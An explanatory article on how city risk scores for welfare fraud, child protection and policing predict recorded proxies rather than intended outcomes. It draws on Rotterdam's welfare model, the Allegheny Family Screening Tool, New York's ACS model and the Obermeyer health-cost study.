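# Objective misspecification in city algorithms for welfare, policing and child protection

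## What city risk scores are trained to predict

A city risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person, family or place. Officials use it to decide where to look first. Local governments in Europe and the United States have built such scores mainly to find welfare payments that break the rules, choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and direct the police. Officials already made these decisions before the models existed.

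Defenders of the scores argue that staff decide inconsistently without them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline staff could already look up a family's history with jails, clinics and earlier reports. But the county had no way to ensure that they used it consistently, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Staff might consider a father's recent trouble with the law in one child's case and overlook it in another's. Critics object to whom the scores single out. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, found that young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch got higher scores, even if they had done nothing suspicious. Both arguments depend on what the scores predict, which is often narrower than the fraud, harm or crime that people take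 them to mean.

### One case, from old files to a home visit

A welfare recipient's risk score in Rotterdam in 2020 was based on the city's investigations of earlier recipients. Each of those cases was labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and an honest mistake counted as fraud. In supervised learning, software searches labeled cases like these for patterns that separate one label from the other.

Rotterdam, with help from the consultancy Accenture, gave the software 315 facts about each person, from age and neighborhood to caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. The software then built a model made up of 500 small decision trees, one after another. Each tree sorts people by up to nine questions and assigns them a value, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left.

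When the city ran the mother's record through the trees, their combined values gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked every recipient by score and referred the top 10% for investigation, so the threshold was a rank rather than a fixed probability. They selected about 1,000 people in an average year. If the mother was one of them, she might have to hand over bank statements or let investigators into her home, and she could lose some or all of her benefit over a small paperwork error. The result of the investigation could then become a training label, since Lighthouse Reports found that the city retrained the model every year on new data.

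### What a city wants and what it records

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for too long. Its labels were narrower than this aim, because they marked each file "yes fraud" or "no fraud", with no obvious way to record that someone had received too little.

The *intended outcome* is what the authority cares about, such as serious harm to a child, whether or not anyone records it. The *proxy target* is the recorded event that developers train a model to predict instead, and a *label* is the value of that target for one past case. *Objective misspecification* is a gap between what developers built a system to predict or optimize and what its owner wants to achieve. This differs from prediction error, because a model can predict its proxy target perfectly and still be misspecified.

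*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the intended outcome Y\* and the proxy Y, and divides the developers' work into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose or construct Y as a recorded stand-in for Y\*. In the prediction step, they estimate Y from the facts at hand. Developers usually test a model by holding back some past cases and checking how well it predicts the labels of those cases, which tests only the prediction step. Nobody can test the measurement step this way, because no file contains Y\*. Developers who never discuss measurement still make an assumption about it, usually that Y and Y\* are the same.

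Official descriptions can obscure the difference between the outcome a score predicts and the harm an agency wants to prevent. On its public web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County describes its hotline score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. In a summary of its research, Allegheny County (2019) described the same tool as predicting a later foster care placement. Some children suffer harm and stay at home, and some placements rest on a mistaken judgment, so a screener who confuses the two outcomes will misread the score.

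### Four faults in a target

Misspecification takes several forms, and they call for different repairs.

- The developers predict the wrong event. A hospital wants to find its sickest patients and predicts who will cost the most.
- The event is right, but the records of it are bad. A police force wants to forecast burglaries and has data only on those that victims reported.
- The recorded event is the agency's own act. A child protection service wants to foresee harm and predicts which children its own staff will seek to remove from home.
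- The score ranks people by risk, although the benefit of acting is what matters. A city gives its debt counseling to the households likeliest to face eviction, including many that counseling cannot save.

Guerdan and colleagues would class much of the first three as outcome measurement error, meaning any systematic difference between Y\* and Y. The finer division is more useful to a designer because the remedies differ. If the label records the wrong event, the designer needs a different target. Bad records call for better recording or a statistical correction. If the agency's own act supplies the label, someone has to find evidence that the agency did not produce. Guerdan and colleagues also list problems that arise because past decisions shaped the data, including selective labels, which exist only for cases that someone chose to investigate.

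The fault of ranking by risk has a compact mathematical form, which Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out. Let X stand for the recorded facts about a family, Y(0) for the outcome if officials do nothing and Y(1) for the outcome if they act. When Y is a harm, the two rules are:

- Target by risk: act if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- Target by benefit: act if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

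Here E[… | X] is the average among families with the same recorded facts, and t is the threshold. Suppose 60% of families of one type come to harm without a visit and 55% with one. For another type, the figures are 30% and 10%. A city that targets by risk visits the first type and prevents 5 harms per 100 visits. Visiting the second type would prevent 20 per 100.

Targeting by risk can still be defended. Liu and colleagues accept that a public body may want to put the neediest first even where help achieves less, and ask only that it say so openly. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk, since each family's file records what happened under only one decision. But they find that most developers estimate neither benefit nor the risk people would face without help. Instead, developers predict the outcome Y from pooled past data in which officials helped some people and not others. High-risk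 people who were protected by past help then look safe, so the model underestimates the risk of the people who respond best to help.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured the effects of predicting the wrong event in American health care. Many health systems there use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. The study examined one such algorithm, using the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program.

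Black and white patients with similar scores from the algorithm went on to have similar medical spending, but the Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending had to understate how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and bias in dealings with doctors, as reasons for the lower spending.

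The paper's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two were equally ill at the margin, using illness counts that would not be available to a working model in advance. The new models that the researchers trained on different labels are a more practical guide. The top group was 14.1% Black when the label was spending and 26.7% Black when it was active chronic conditions. The top group's share of all spending fell modestly, from 16.5% to 12.1%. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. A label that combined health with spending reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%, from 48,772 to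 7,758.

Liu and colleagues think the choice to predict spending was more than a blunder, since hospitals collect data to bill insurers and those data record spending. The program was also partly meant to save money, which makes future cost a natural target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this but argue that such programs work by preventing medical crises and do not lower costs across the board, so even a designer who wants to save money would do better to predict avoidable emergencies.

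### Reading the accuracy figures

Reports on city risk scores rely on a few measures, all calculated from a table like the one below. The 1,000 cases in this table are invented.

| | Event recorded | No event recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases in which it occurs, here 60 of 150, or 40%. The *true positive rate* is the share of cases with the event that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the event whom the model flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are mistaken, which in this table is 90 of 150, or 60%.

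Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is 87%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 90%. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in data from an agency in the American Midwest. Their best model built on standard risk assessments predicted whether children would return to their birth parents with 86.4% accuracy, but it identified only 16.7% of the cases in which they did not.

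The *AUC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the model in the table gave only two scores, flagged and not flagged, its AUC would be 0.75.

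The base rate depends on the chosen proxy target as well as the population. Allegheny County reports that among children in reports to its hotline between 2010 and 2014, 49% were the subject of a new report within two years and 9% entered foster care. A model's precision changes with the base rate, even when its true and false positive rates stay the same. With a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, the hypothetical model's precision is 86% if half the cases have the event, but only 61% if 21% do. Both base rates come from Rotterdam, where about half of the training files were labeled as fraud, while investigators found a violation in about 21% of randomly chosen recipients, as Lighthouse Reports learned from internal documents.

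Every cell of such a table counts recorded events. If 30 of the 90 supposed false alarms were real cases that nobody had documented, precision for the intended outcome would be 60% instead of 40%, but the city could not detect this from its own files.

### The main systems

Most of the evidence on how cities choose what to predict comes from five systems, two of them used in policing. PredPol, a California company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold forecasts of where crime would occur. Chicago's police used the Strategic Subject List to rank individuals by their risk of involvement in gun violence. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that policing algorithms in general predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely police watch different groups.

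| System | Years | Decision supported | Proxy target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam welfare model | 2017–2021 | Whose benefits to investigate | "Yes fraud" label from a past investigation | Suspended in 2021 |
| Amsterdam Smart Check | Pilot in 2023 | Which welfare applications to investigate | "Investigation worthy" label from past cases | Out of use |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Since August 2016 | Which child protection reports to investigate | Version 1: a new report after screening out, or placement after screening in, within two years. Version 2 (December 2018): placement | In use, according to the county |
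| PredPol/Geolitica | 2012–2023 | Where to send patrols | Crimes in police records, by type, place and time | Discontinued |
| Chicago Strategic Subject List | 2013–2019 | Which individuals police should warn or watch | Recorded involvement in a shooting or homicide | Discontinued |

Amsterdam's pilot ran between April and July 2023 according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The city announced that November that it would shelve the project.

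### The order of choices

Designers who start with the available data choose what a score predicts before deciding what it is for. It is better to start with a written purpose that states whose situation should improve, in what way, and through which official action. Amsterdam had a goal specific enough to test in a pilot. Lighthouse Reports found in the city's internal documents that it aimed to investigate fewer applicants while rejecting a higher share of those investigated. But the city trained its model on staff judgments about which applications deserved a closer look, not on which ones it had rejected.

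The designer next considers what action the score will lead to, because a score used to offer help may need a different target from one used to impose a penalty. At this stage the designer also decides whether to rank people by risk or by expected benefit, and works out what officials would do without a model. Liu and colleagues note that officials would usually rely on a mix of priority categories and personal discretion, which has its own biases.

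The designer then lists the recorded events that could stand in for the intended outcome, and checks who records each one, whose cases are missing and how often it occurs. These checks rule out some events immediately. Allegheny's developers thought deaths and near-deaths would be useful outcomes to predict, for example, but one county has too few of them to model. For the remaining events, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which the designer imagines a model that predicts the event perfectly and asks what would still be worrying about it. Any remaining concern is probably about the target, and more data or a better algorithm will not remove it.

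After choosing a target, the designer compares the training cases with the people the city will score, sets the threshold, decides how far staff may depart from the score, and picks a fairness requirement. The next steps are to check the score against outcomes that the agency does not itself produce, and to run a trial of whether people fare better when officials use it. The conditions for changing the target or abandoning the system belong in the original statement of purpose, since they will be harder to agree on once the city has paid for a model and reorganized its staff around it.

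## Choosing what to predict in child protection

When someone reports a child to Allegheny County's child protection hotline, staff either *screen in* the report, sending an investigator to the family, or *screen out* the report, closing it without an investigation. State law requires the county to start investigating within 24 hours if the report is of abuse or severe neglect, which makes it a "child protective services" report. Staff have a choice only over "general protective services" reports. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) lists neglect, truancy and substance use by parents as examples, and classes 79% of the county's 2017 reports as general. According to Allegheny County, staff screened out 52% of general reports between April 2010 and May 2016.

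The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps with reports that don't allege physical or sexual abuse. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, which relays Associated Press reporting, describes neglect cases that range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene. The serious abuse and neglect that the county most wants to prevent may come later or not at all. The developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, chose to predict events over the next two years and left staff to assess the current allegation. They took the idea from hospitals, where a readmission risk score prompts doctors to look beyond a patient's current illness.

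A needless investigation brings a family stigma and disruption, although it is also how some families get services. A child whom staff wrongly screen out may suffer further abuse.

### Recorded events that could stand in for harm

To predict harm itself, the developers would have needed records of children whom nobody investigated, helped or removed from home after a report. Allegheny County acknowledges that no such data exist in child protection, because the hotline's decision changes what happens to the child. The developers therefore had to predict events that are recorded for other purposes.

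The table compares five of them. A *re-referral* is a new report about a child who has been reported before. An allegation is *substantiated* when the agency's investigators find that the evidence supports it. *Placement* is a court-ordered removal into out-of-home care. The Allegheny figures come from the county. The New York figures come from The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) and from a presentation by Weiner and Chor (2019), *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services*.

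| Recorded event | Closeness to serious harm | Frequency | Who produces the record | Racial skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | Weak, since a call is only an allegation | 49% of reported children within two years (Allegheny) | Neighbors, teachers and other callers | Callers report Black families at seven times the white rate (New York) |
| Substantiated allegation | Close for physical or sexual abuse, loose for neglect | 5.7% within two years, counting severe harm only (New York) | The agency's investigators | Carries over the skew in reports and adds any in investigators' judgment |
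| Placement | Fairly close, but includes mistaken removals and misses harmed children who stay home | 9% within two years (Allegheny) | A judge, in a case to which the agency is a party | Black families are 13 times as likely to have a child removed (New York) |
| Hospital-treated injury | Close for physical harm, but includes accidents and misses most neglect | Rare for any one kind of injury | Hospital staff | Outside the agency's control, but Black families can face more scrutiny over injuries |
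| Death or near-death from maltreatment | Closest | 21 previously reported children in about five years (Allegheny) | Whoever attributes the event to maltreatment | Too few cases to measure |

The 21 children who died or nearly died were too few to train a model on. All had been reported more than 50 days before the event, and staff had screened out 10 of them. Even a perfect hotline score would miss many other deaths. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby*, half of the Allegheny children who died in connection with abuse or neglect were unknown to the child welfare system, so there was no call to score. Labels are generally scarce for severe outcomes. In *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) examined 50 papers and agency reports on American child welfare algorithms, 28 of which predicted the risk of future maltreatment. They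 warn that severe abuse is a statistical outlier, and that regression models, which fit the typical case, tend to do badly on outliers.

Substantiation is a flawed measure of whether a report was true. Allegheny's developers wanted to know how often children whom staff had screened out later turned out to be victims, but they could not use substantiation because general protective services reports have no very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment. Elsewhere the label exists but covers very different situations. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) cites federal data in which 61% of substantiated cases involved neglect alone, and argues that the term is loose enough to give agencies wide leeway.

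Hospital records have the advantage of being written outside the child protection agency. The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) used them to measure harm to children. They are less convenient as a training label. In Allegheny, even among children with the highest possible placement score, only 0.65% had hospital treatment for a self-inflicted injury, and a child who goes hungry or misses school may never reach an emergency room. A developer who trains a model on injuries also can no longer use those same injuries as independent evidence that the score works.

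### Allegheny's two targets

With deaths too rare and substantiation unusable, the developers worked backward from what a good hotline decision would look like. If staff were right to screen out a report, few people should call again about the child. If they were right to screen in, the investigated children should include many whom a court later removed. Version 1, which the county launched in August 2016, accordingly contained two models. With X again standing for the recorded facts, they estimated:

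- P(re-referral within two years | X, screened out)
- P(placement within two years | X, screened in)

The bar means "given". The developers added the screening decision to each condition because an investigation changes what happens next. In past data, callers reported 53% of screened-out children again within two years, compared with 45% of screened-in children. Courts placed 13% of screened-in children outside their homes, compared with 5% of screened-out children. A single model trained on both groups would have partly learned which children hotline staff had chosen to investigate.

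The placement model rests on a debatable definition of success. If investigations protect children, one might expect fewer placements among investigated families and count a high number as failure. Allegheny County considers this objection and answers that a substantial share of placements are probably unavoidable, so a good screener should find those families early. That is a fair answer for children who are in danger whatever anyone does, but it fits less well where timely help would have kept the family together, and a placement label does not distinguish the two cases.

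The county then merged the models' results. Each model ranked a child from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest number that either model gave to any child in the report. In an example from Allegheny County, an older child scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. The screener could not tell from that number whether the family was likely to lose a child or only to be reported again, although re-referral was about five times as common as placement.

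### Why the county dropped re-referral

Version 2 replaced the two models with one that predicts placement. The county began using it in December 2018 and gives four reasons for the change.

Repeat calls often have little to do with danger. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, so their children could get high re-referral scores. The developers concluded that the model's scores were only weakly linked to serious abuse and neglect.

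The county also describes the initial report as the most racially disproportionate step in the process, and argues that a model forecasting new reports would therefore tend to overrepresent Black children. The New York figures in the table show a wider gap for removals than for reports, but the removal gap includes the reporting gap. If both ratios compare whole populations, then among families already reported, Black families are about 13/7, or 1.9, times as likely as white families to have a child removed. A hotline score ranks only reported families, so 1.9 is a better guide than 13 to the skew in a placement target. The equivalent figure for re-referral would compare how often callers report Black and white families a *second* time. The county infers this from first reports, which is plausible but indirect.

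Another reason came from hotline staff, who increasingly did not recognize calls with high re-referral scores as cases for investigation. Their view is useful evidence because screeners hear details that never enter a database, but it cannot settle the choice of target. The county kept placement as a target even though staff had similar doubts about it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that many children with very high placement scores were older, with long histories of services, and that the allegations about them did not "feel like abuse/neglect" to screeners.

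It could defend the different treatment with its last reason, a comparison of both scores with children's hospital visits for injuries. Once the developers knew a child's placement score, the re-referral score added nothing of value. This comparison is the strongest of the four reasons because it uses evidence from outside the agency.

The county's explanation does not mention a drawback of the change. The *Frequently-Asked Questions* had defended re-referral as independent of the child welfare system, since reports come from the community. By dropping it, the county brought its predictions closer to serious harm but gave up the target that its own staff could influence least. The area under the curve for placement rose from 0.70 in Version 1 to 0.76 in Version 2, partly because of a new statistical method, but this improvement does not show that placement was the right outcome to predict.

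### Placement as the system's own act

A child enters foster care after county staff investigate the family and the county takes part in a court case. Critics object that a model trained to predict placements may learn which families the system tends to separate, whether or not those children were in the most danger. If caseworkers and courts have treated some families too harshly, the model will rate similar families as high-risk and will look accurate when officials treat them the same way.

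The county's first reply is that it does not make the final decision. A judge orders placement, and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers, so the Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. A high score may lead to an investigation, but the county also withholds the score from investigators and courts.

The developers go further than the county and accept the objection in principle. They write in Allegheny County's methodology report for Version 2 that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine, and that there are "valid concerns" that the model predicts an "institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying risk. To defend the model, they compared its scores with hospital records and found that children with higher scores had more injuries.

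That is a better reply than the one about judges. A judge can refuse a removal, which guards against the agency's worst mistakes, but judges rule only on families who reach court, and the agency has a large influence on which families do. Under Version 1, about 9% of the general reports that staff screened in led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. Many placements therefore come soon after the investigation that the score is meant to guide.

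Caseworkers' impressions can also shape the record long before a hearing. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed 2,000 cases from Washington State, where investigators had filled in a standard risk assessment. When they modeled the overall risk rating from the items on the form, the parent's "cooperation with agency" had the highest odds ratio. Each additional point of concern about it multiplied the odds of a higher risk rating by about 1.5. A parent who distrusts the agency may therefore appear dangerous on paper, and an official's relationship with a parent can end up in data that look like facts about the child. The study concerns risk ratings in another state, so it does not show that Allegheny's placements have the same flaw.

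Defenders of using placement still have a strong case. In the county's historical data, half of the children in the highest-risk group were placed within two years if staff screened them in, and nine in ten were the subject of a new report if staff screened them out. Staff had been screening out one in four of these children, while investigating 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1% led to placement. Whatever one thinks of foster care, these two groups of families faced very different chances of losing a child, and hotline staff were not reliably telling them apart. Erin Dalton, then the director of the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that workers should not have to make as many as 16,000 screening decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

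### Poverty and past contact with services

Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* quotes Richard Wexler, director of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, who thinks this kind of accuracy proves very little. If an investigator mistakes a family's poverty for neglect and the family is still poor a year later, another investigator is likely to make the same mistake. A model that flagged the family will seem to have predicted neglect, when it has only predicted that the family would stay poor and the agency would keep mistaking poverty for neglect. Testing the model against the agency's own decisions can't rule this out, because the same error would appear in both the prediction and the outcome.

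Critics had reason to worry about Allegheny's data. Version 1 of the tool drew on records of cash assistance and food stamps, publicly funded mental health care, jail bookings and neighborhood poverty. It also counted earlier reports about a family, including unsubstantiated ones. A family that could pay for private therapy would appear less often in these records than one that relied on the county.

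The county replies that using services does not automatically raise a score. It says that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who received none. That disproves the simplest version of the charge, but it leaves the other 55% unexplained. The county removed benefits records from Version 2 because the incoming data had stopped matching the data behind the original model. It did not present the change as an answer to critics.

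Past contact with the authorities still affects the risk score. The county says the older children whose high scores puzzled screeners were rated high-risk because of their considerable history with child protection and other services. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions elsewhere and found that when they disagreed with a score, they often gave the algorithm's overemphasis on historical data as the reason.

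The county again cites hospital records, which show that these older children do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. So their scores reflect more than old paperwork. But although the prediction may be sound, a higher risk of injury does not mean that a parent is to blame or that a child protection investigation is the right response. The county seems to agree, since it has discussed steering these teenagers away from the child welfare system toward support that suits them better.

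### New York's narrower target

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a risk score at a later stage. The model runs on about the tenth day, after the agency has opened a case. ACS conducts roughly 50,000 investigations a year and has enough senior staff to give about 3,000 of these cases an extra review, so it uses the score to choose which ones. A reviewer who finds gaps can have the investigators do more, such as interview relatives or consult clinical experts.

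ACS wanted to find children at risk of severe harm. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the proxy target is a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. This leaves out neglect, which Defector reports was the only allegation in 75% of the agency's 2023 cases. A family whose only recorded problem is a lack of food should therefore not be labeled positive. New York's target is closer to harm than Allegheny's, and it meets part of Wexler's objection.

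Substantiated allegations are a less independent measure, because ACS investigators decide what counts as substantiated without a judge. They can substantiate only allegations that someone has reported and they have investigated, and The Markup found that callers report Black families far more often. In an internal audit, which The Markup obtained through a public records request, the agency conceded that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" and warned that "poor or biased proxies" can harm families.

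A narrow target also has few positive cases, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Weiner and Chor describe an early version of the model, trained on about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in 2013 or 2014. At a threshold that flagged about the top 15% of children, it caught half of those who later had a severe-harm finding and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest. Out of 1,000 children, 57 would have such a finding, and the model would flag about 28 of them along with about 113 others. One flag in five would be correct, which is more than three times the base rate. ACS now reviews only about 6% of its investigations, so a larger share of its flags may be correct. Even so, according to the internal audit, the predictions for the hundreds of selected cases are "more likely to be incorrect than correct".

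The audit also compared the model with ACS's earlier rules, such as whether the child was under one year old or the caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol, and found that the model was better at identifying past cases that ended in harm. For a review team that cannot take every case, this comparison matters more than the raw share of false alarms. ACS told The Markup that it had not studied how the extra review affects outcomes for children, including removals, and that a suitable experiment was not feasible.

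The narrower target did not remove poverty from the model's inputs. The Markup counted 279 variables, among them the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's mental health and the number and length of calls to the agency. Defector also lists the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent can meet the child's basic needs for food, clothing and shelter. ACS has since retrained the model on investigations from 2012 to 2022, and the city says the model now uses only the agency's administrative data.

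Those data can include a family's attempts to get help. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 Black parents and more than 1,300 pages of public records. One mother went to a police station to report an assault by her child's father, and ACS came to her home that night. Investigators found no maltreatment but still referred her to the agency's preventive services. A second ACS model, which predicts repeat maltreatment, has at least 21 inputs that record enrollment in therapy-based services of this kind, though Washington's count does not show whether enrollment raises or lowers a score.

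ACS uses different targets for other decisions. To help allocate 100 housing vouchers among families in its preventive services, it predicts which families will apply for and qualify for a homeless shelter within a year. That event is close to the need a voucher meets. A family flagged by mistake is offered help with housing, while a mistaken flag at Allegheny's hotline can lead to an investigation.

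### What Allegheny predicts now

Allegheny County has kept placement as its only target. A third version of the tool was in use by July 2019. In an April 2024 review of research on such models, the county's Department of Human Services describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report.

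## Choosing what to predict in welfare-fraud checks

When a city investigation finds that a welfare payment is wrong, the recipient may have lied, misread a form, reported a new job too late or been underpaid for months. The right response depends on which of these happened. Developers train the model on records produced by the agency's own staff, as with foster care placements in Allegheny County. Welfare records have a further weakness, because staff may enter all of these events under one heading.

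### Fraud, error, late reports and underpayments

A payment can be wrong in at least four ways:

- *Deliberate fraud*: the recipient knowingly hides something, such as a job or a partner's wages, to get more money.
- *Honest error*: the recipient gives wrong or incomplete information without meaning to.
- *Late report*: the recipient's circumstances change, and the office hears of it only after paying the old amount.
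- *Underpayment*: the recipient gets less than the law allows.

Fraud and error differ in intent, which a bank statement does not show. A €200 deposit from a weekend job looks the same whether the recipient hid it or forgot to report it. *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024), a motion Rotterdam's city council adopted that May, lists ordinary lapses that can have consequences for recipients, such as accepting a gift, unintentionally failing to report a paid job or filling in a form wrongly. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation with Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam attributes many violations to the legal duty to report even small changes immediately, through a process that many recipients do not understand.

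Suppose a city uses one label for the first three situations, and each wrong payment has a single cause. With X again standing for the recorded facts about a person, a model trained on that label estimates a sum:

P(label = yes | X) = P(fraud | X) + P(error | X) + P(late report | X)

In a hypothetical example, 2% of one group of recipients commit fraud and 28% make errors or report late, while the figures for a second group are 15% and 5%. A model that perfectly predicts the merged label ranks the first group higher, at 30% against 20%, although fraud is more than seven times as common in the second. That ranking suits a city that plans to help people fix their paperwork, but it would send fraud investigators to the wrong group.

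### How Rotterdam defined its target

In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report on the first version of the city's model, the project team explains that it chose to predict *onrechtmatigheid*, or unlawfulness, which it defined as receiving more benefit than one is entitled to. It decided against predicting deliberate fraud because the available records could not always prove intent. The team also considered predicting different kinds of violation separately, or accounting for how much money the city could expect to reclaim, but put off both ideas because they required more data and more complex models.

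To turn the definition into labels, the team marked a past investigation as unlawful if at least one of three things was true:

- The file recorded a sum of money to reclaim.
- The city ended the person's current benefit.
- The city adjusted the person's current benefit.

This rule is broader than the definition because it covers adjustments that raised the benefit as well as those that lowered it. If an investigator found that someone was getting too little and staff recorded the increase as an adjustment, that person would have entered the training data as an example of unlawfulness.

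| Situation | A suitable response | Label under Rotterdam's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate fraud | Reclaim the money and consider a penalty | Unlawful, once investigators find it |
| Honest error | Correct the payment and explain the rule | Unlawful, if the city reclaimed money or changed the benefit |
| Late report | Adjust the payment before a debt grows | Unlawful, if the city reclaimed money or changed the benefit |
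| Underpayment | Pay the difference | Unlawful if staff recorded an adjustment, otherwise lawful |

When the city had investigated someone several times, the team used the person's data from just before the first investigation that found something. A recipient whom investigators had cleared twice and caught once therefore counted as a positive case. Some records were also wrong, and staff had to check the results in the system against the letters the city had sent.

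A good argument for a broad target is that overpaid recipients build up debt whether or not they meant to deceive anyone, so both they and the city gain if someone notices early. This fits the city's stated aim of early correction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for its Rotterdam investigation. A merged label would do little harm if a high score led only to a phone call and a corrected payment.

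But according to the 2018 report, the team wanted to reduce wrongful spending, catch more fraudsters and bother law-abiding recipients less. It estimated that reinvestigating the roughly 3,000 people with the highest scores would save about €2 million a year through ended benefits and reclaimed money. The estimate did not include underpayments. Rotterdam's label could suit a correction service, but the city used the resulting scores to choose people for investigations that could lead to them losing their income.

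The merged label also made it hard to tell what the model was good at finding. In a 2017 pilot, investigators checked 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without knowing which group each person was in. The city ended the benefits of 22.5% of the high scorers and 8.9% of the random group. Yet it reclaimed money from nearly the same share of each, 23.8% and 24.8%. In this small sample, the score helped find people whose benefits the city would end, but not people who owed it money.

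While preparing the pilot, the team also found that 8% of the high scorers on its lists had already left welfare for work or study, compared with 3% of the random group. It suspected that frequent contact with the welfare office came before both good and bad exits, while the model had learned only from the bad ones. Investigating people who were about to start a job would waste staff time and might discourage them, so the team suggested a separate score for leaving welfare successfully. Job counselors could have used that score to find people who needed only a little more help to leave.

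### The 315 inputs

Rotterdam took over the model's development from Accenture in 2018. The version that journalists later examined dates from 2020 and 2021. It has 315 inputs and a sequence of 500 decision trees, known as a *gradient boosting machine*.

Each input has to describe what the city knew before an investigation began. The first data the project team received was extracted after the investigations, and a model trained on it rated people living in Suriname or Breda as unusually likely to be receiving benefits unlawfully. Nobody living outside Rotterdam is entitled to its welfare payments, so investigators had almost certainly discovered the real addresses and entered them in the files, which made their findings inputs to the model. The team then wrote a script, named Tardis, to reconstruct each file as it stood just before the investigation.

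That fixed the timing of the data but not their quality. WIRED counted 54 inputs, or 17% of the total, that depended on caseworkers' subjective assessments. Other inputs recorded the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sports and how often they had emailed the city. One field held general comments, which the developers converted to 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if not. A note that a recipient "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that the recipient was motivated. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their remarks would feed into a fraud score.

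The strongest inputs in the pilot version mostly concerned the welfare office's own activity, such as a person's number of appointments in the past year and any earlier fraud investigations. The project team's favorable interpretation was that the model combined information from thousands of routine entries that meant little individually. But the team also asked whether people with a lot of contact were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to get caught. Nobody could tell from the labels, because they recorded only violations that investigators had found.

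### The audit of 2021

In April 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), an independent body that examines the city's administration, published *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology"), a critical report on the city's algorithms that used the welfare model as an example. The auditors found that the city had not organized responsibility for the model well. They could not trace which choices officials had made on ethical questions, and a recipient called in for a new investigation could not see clearly what part the algorithm had played in it. They also warned that low literacy, one of the model's inputs, could stand in for other characteristics and bias the results. The city had not taken enough precautions against this.

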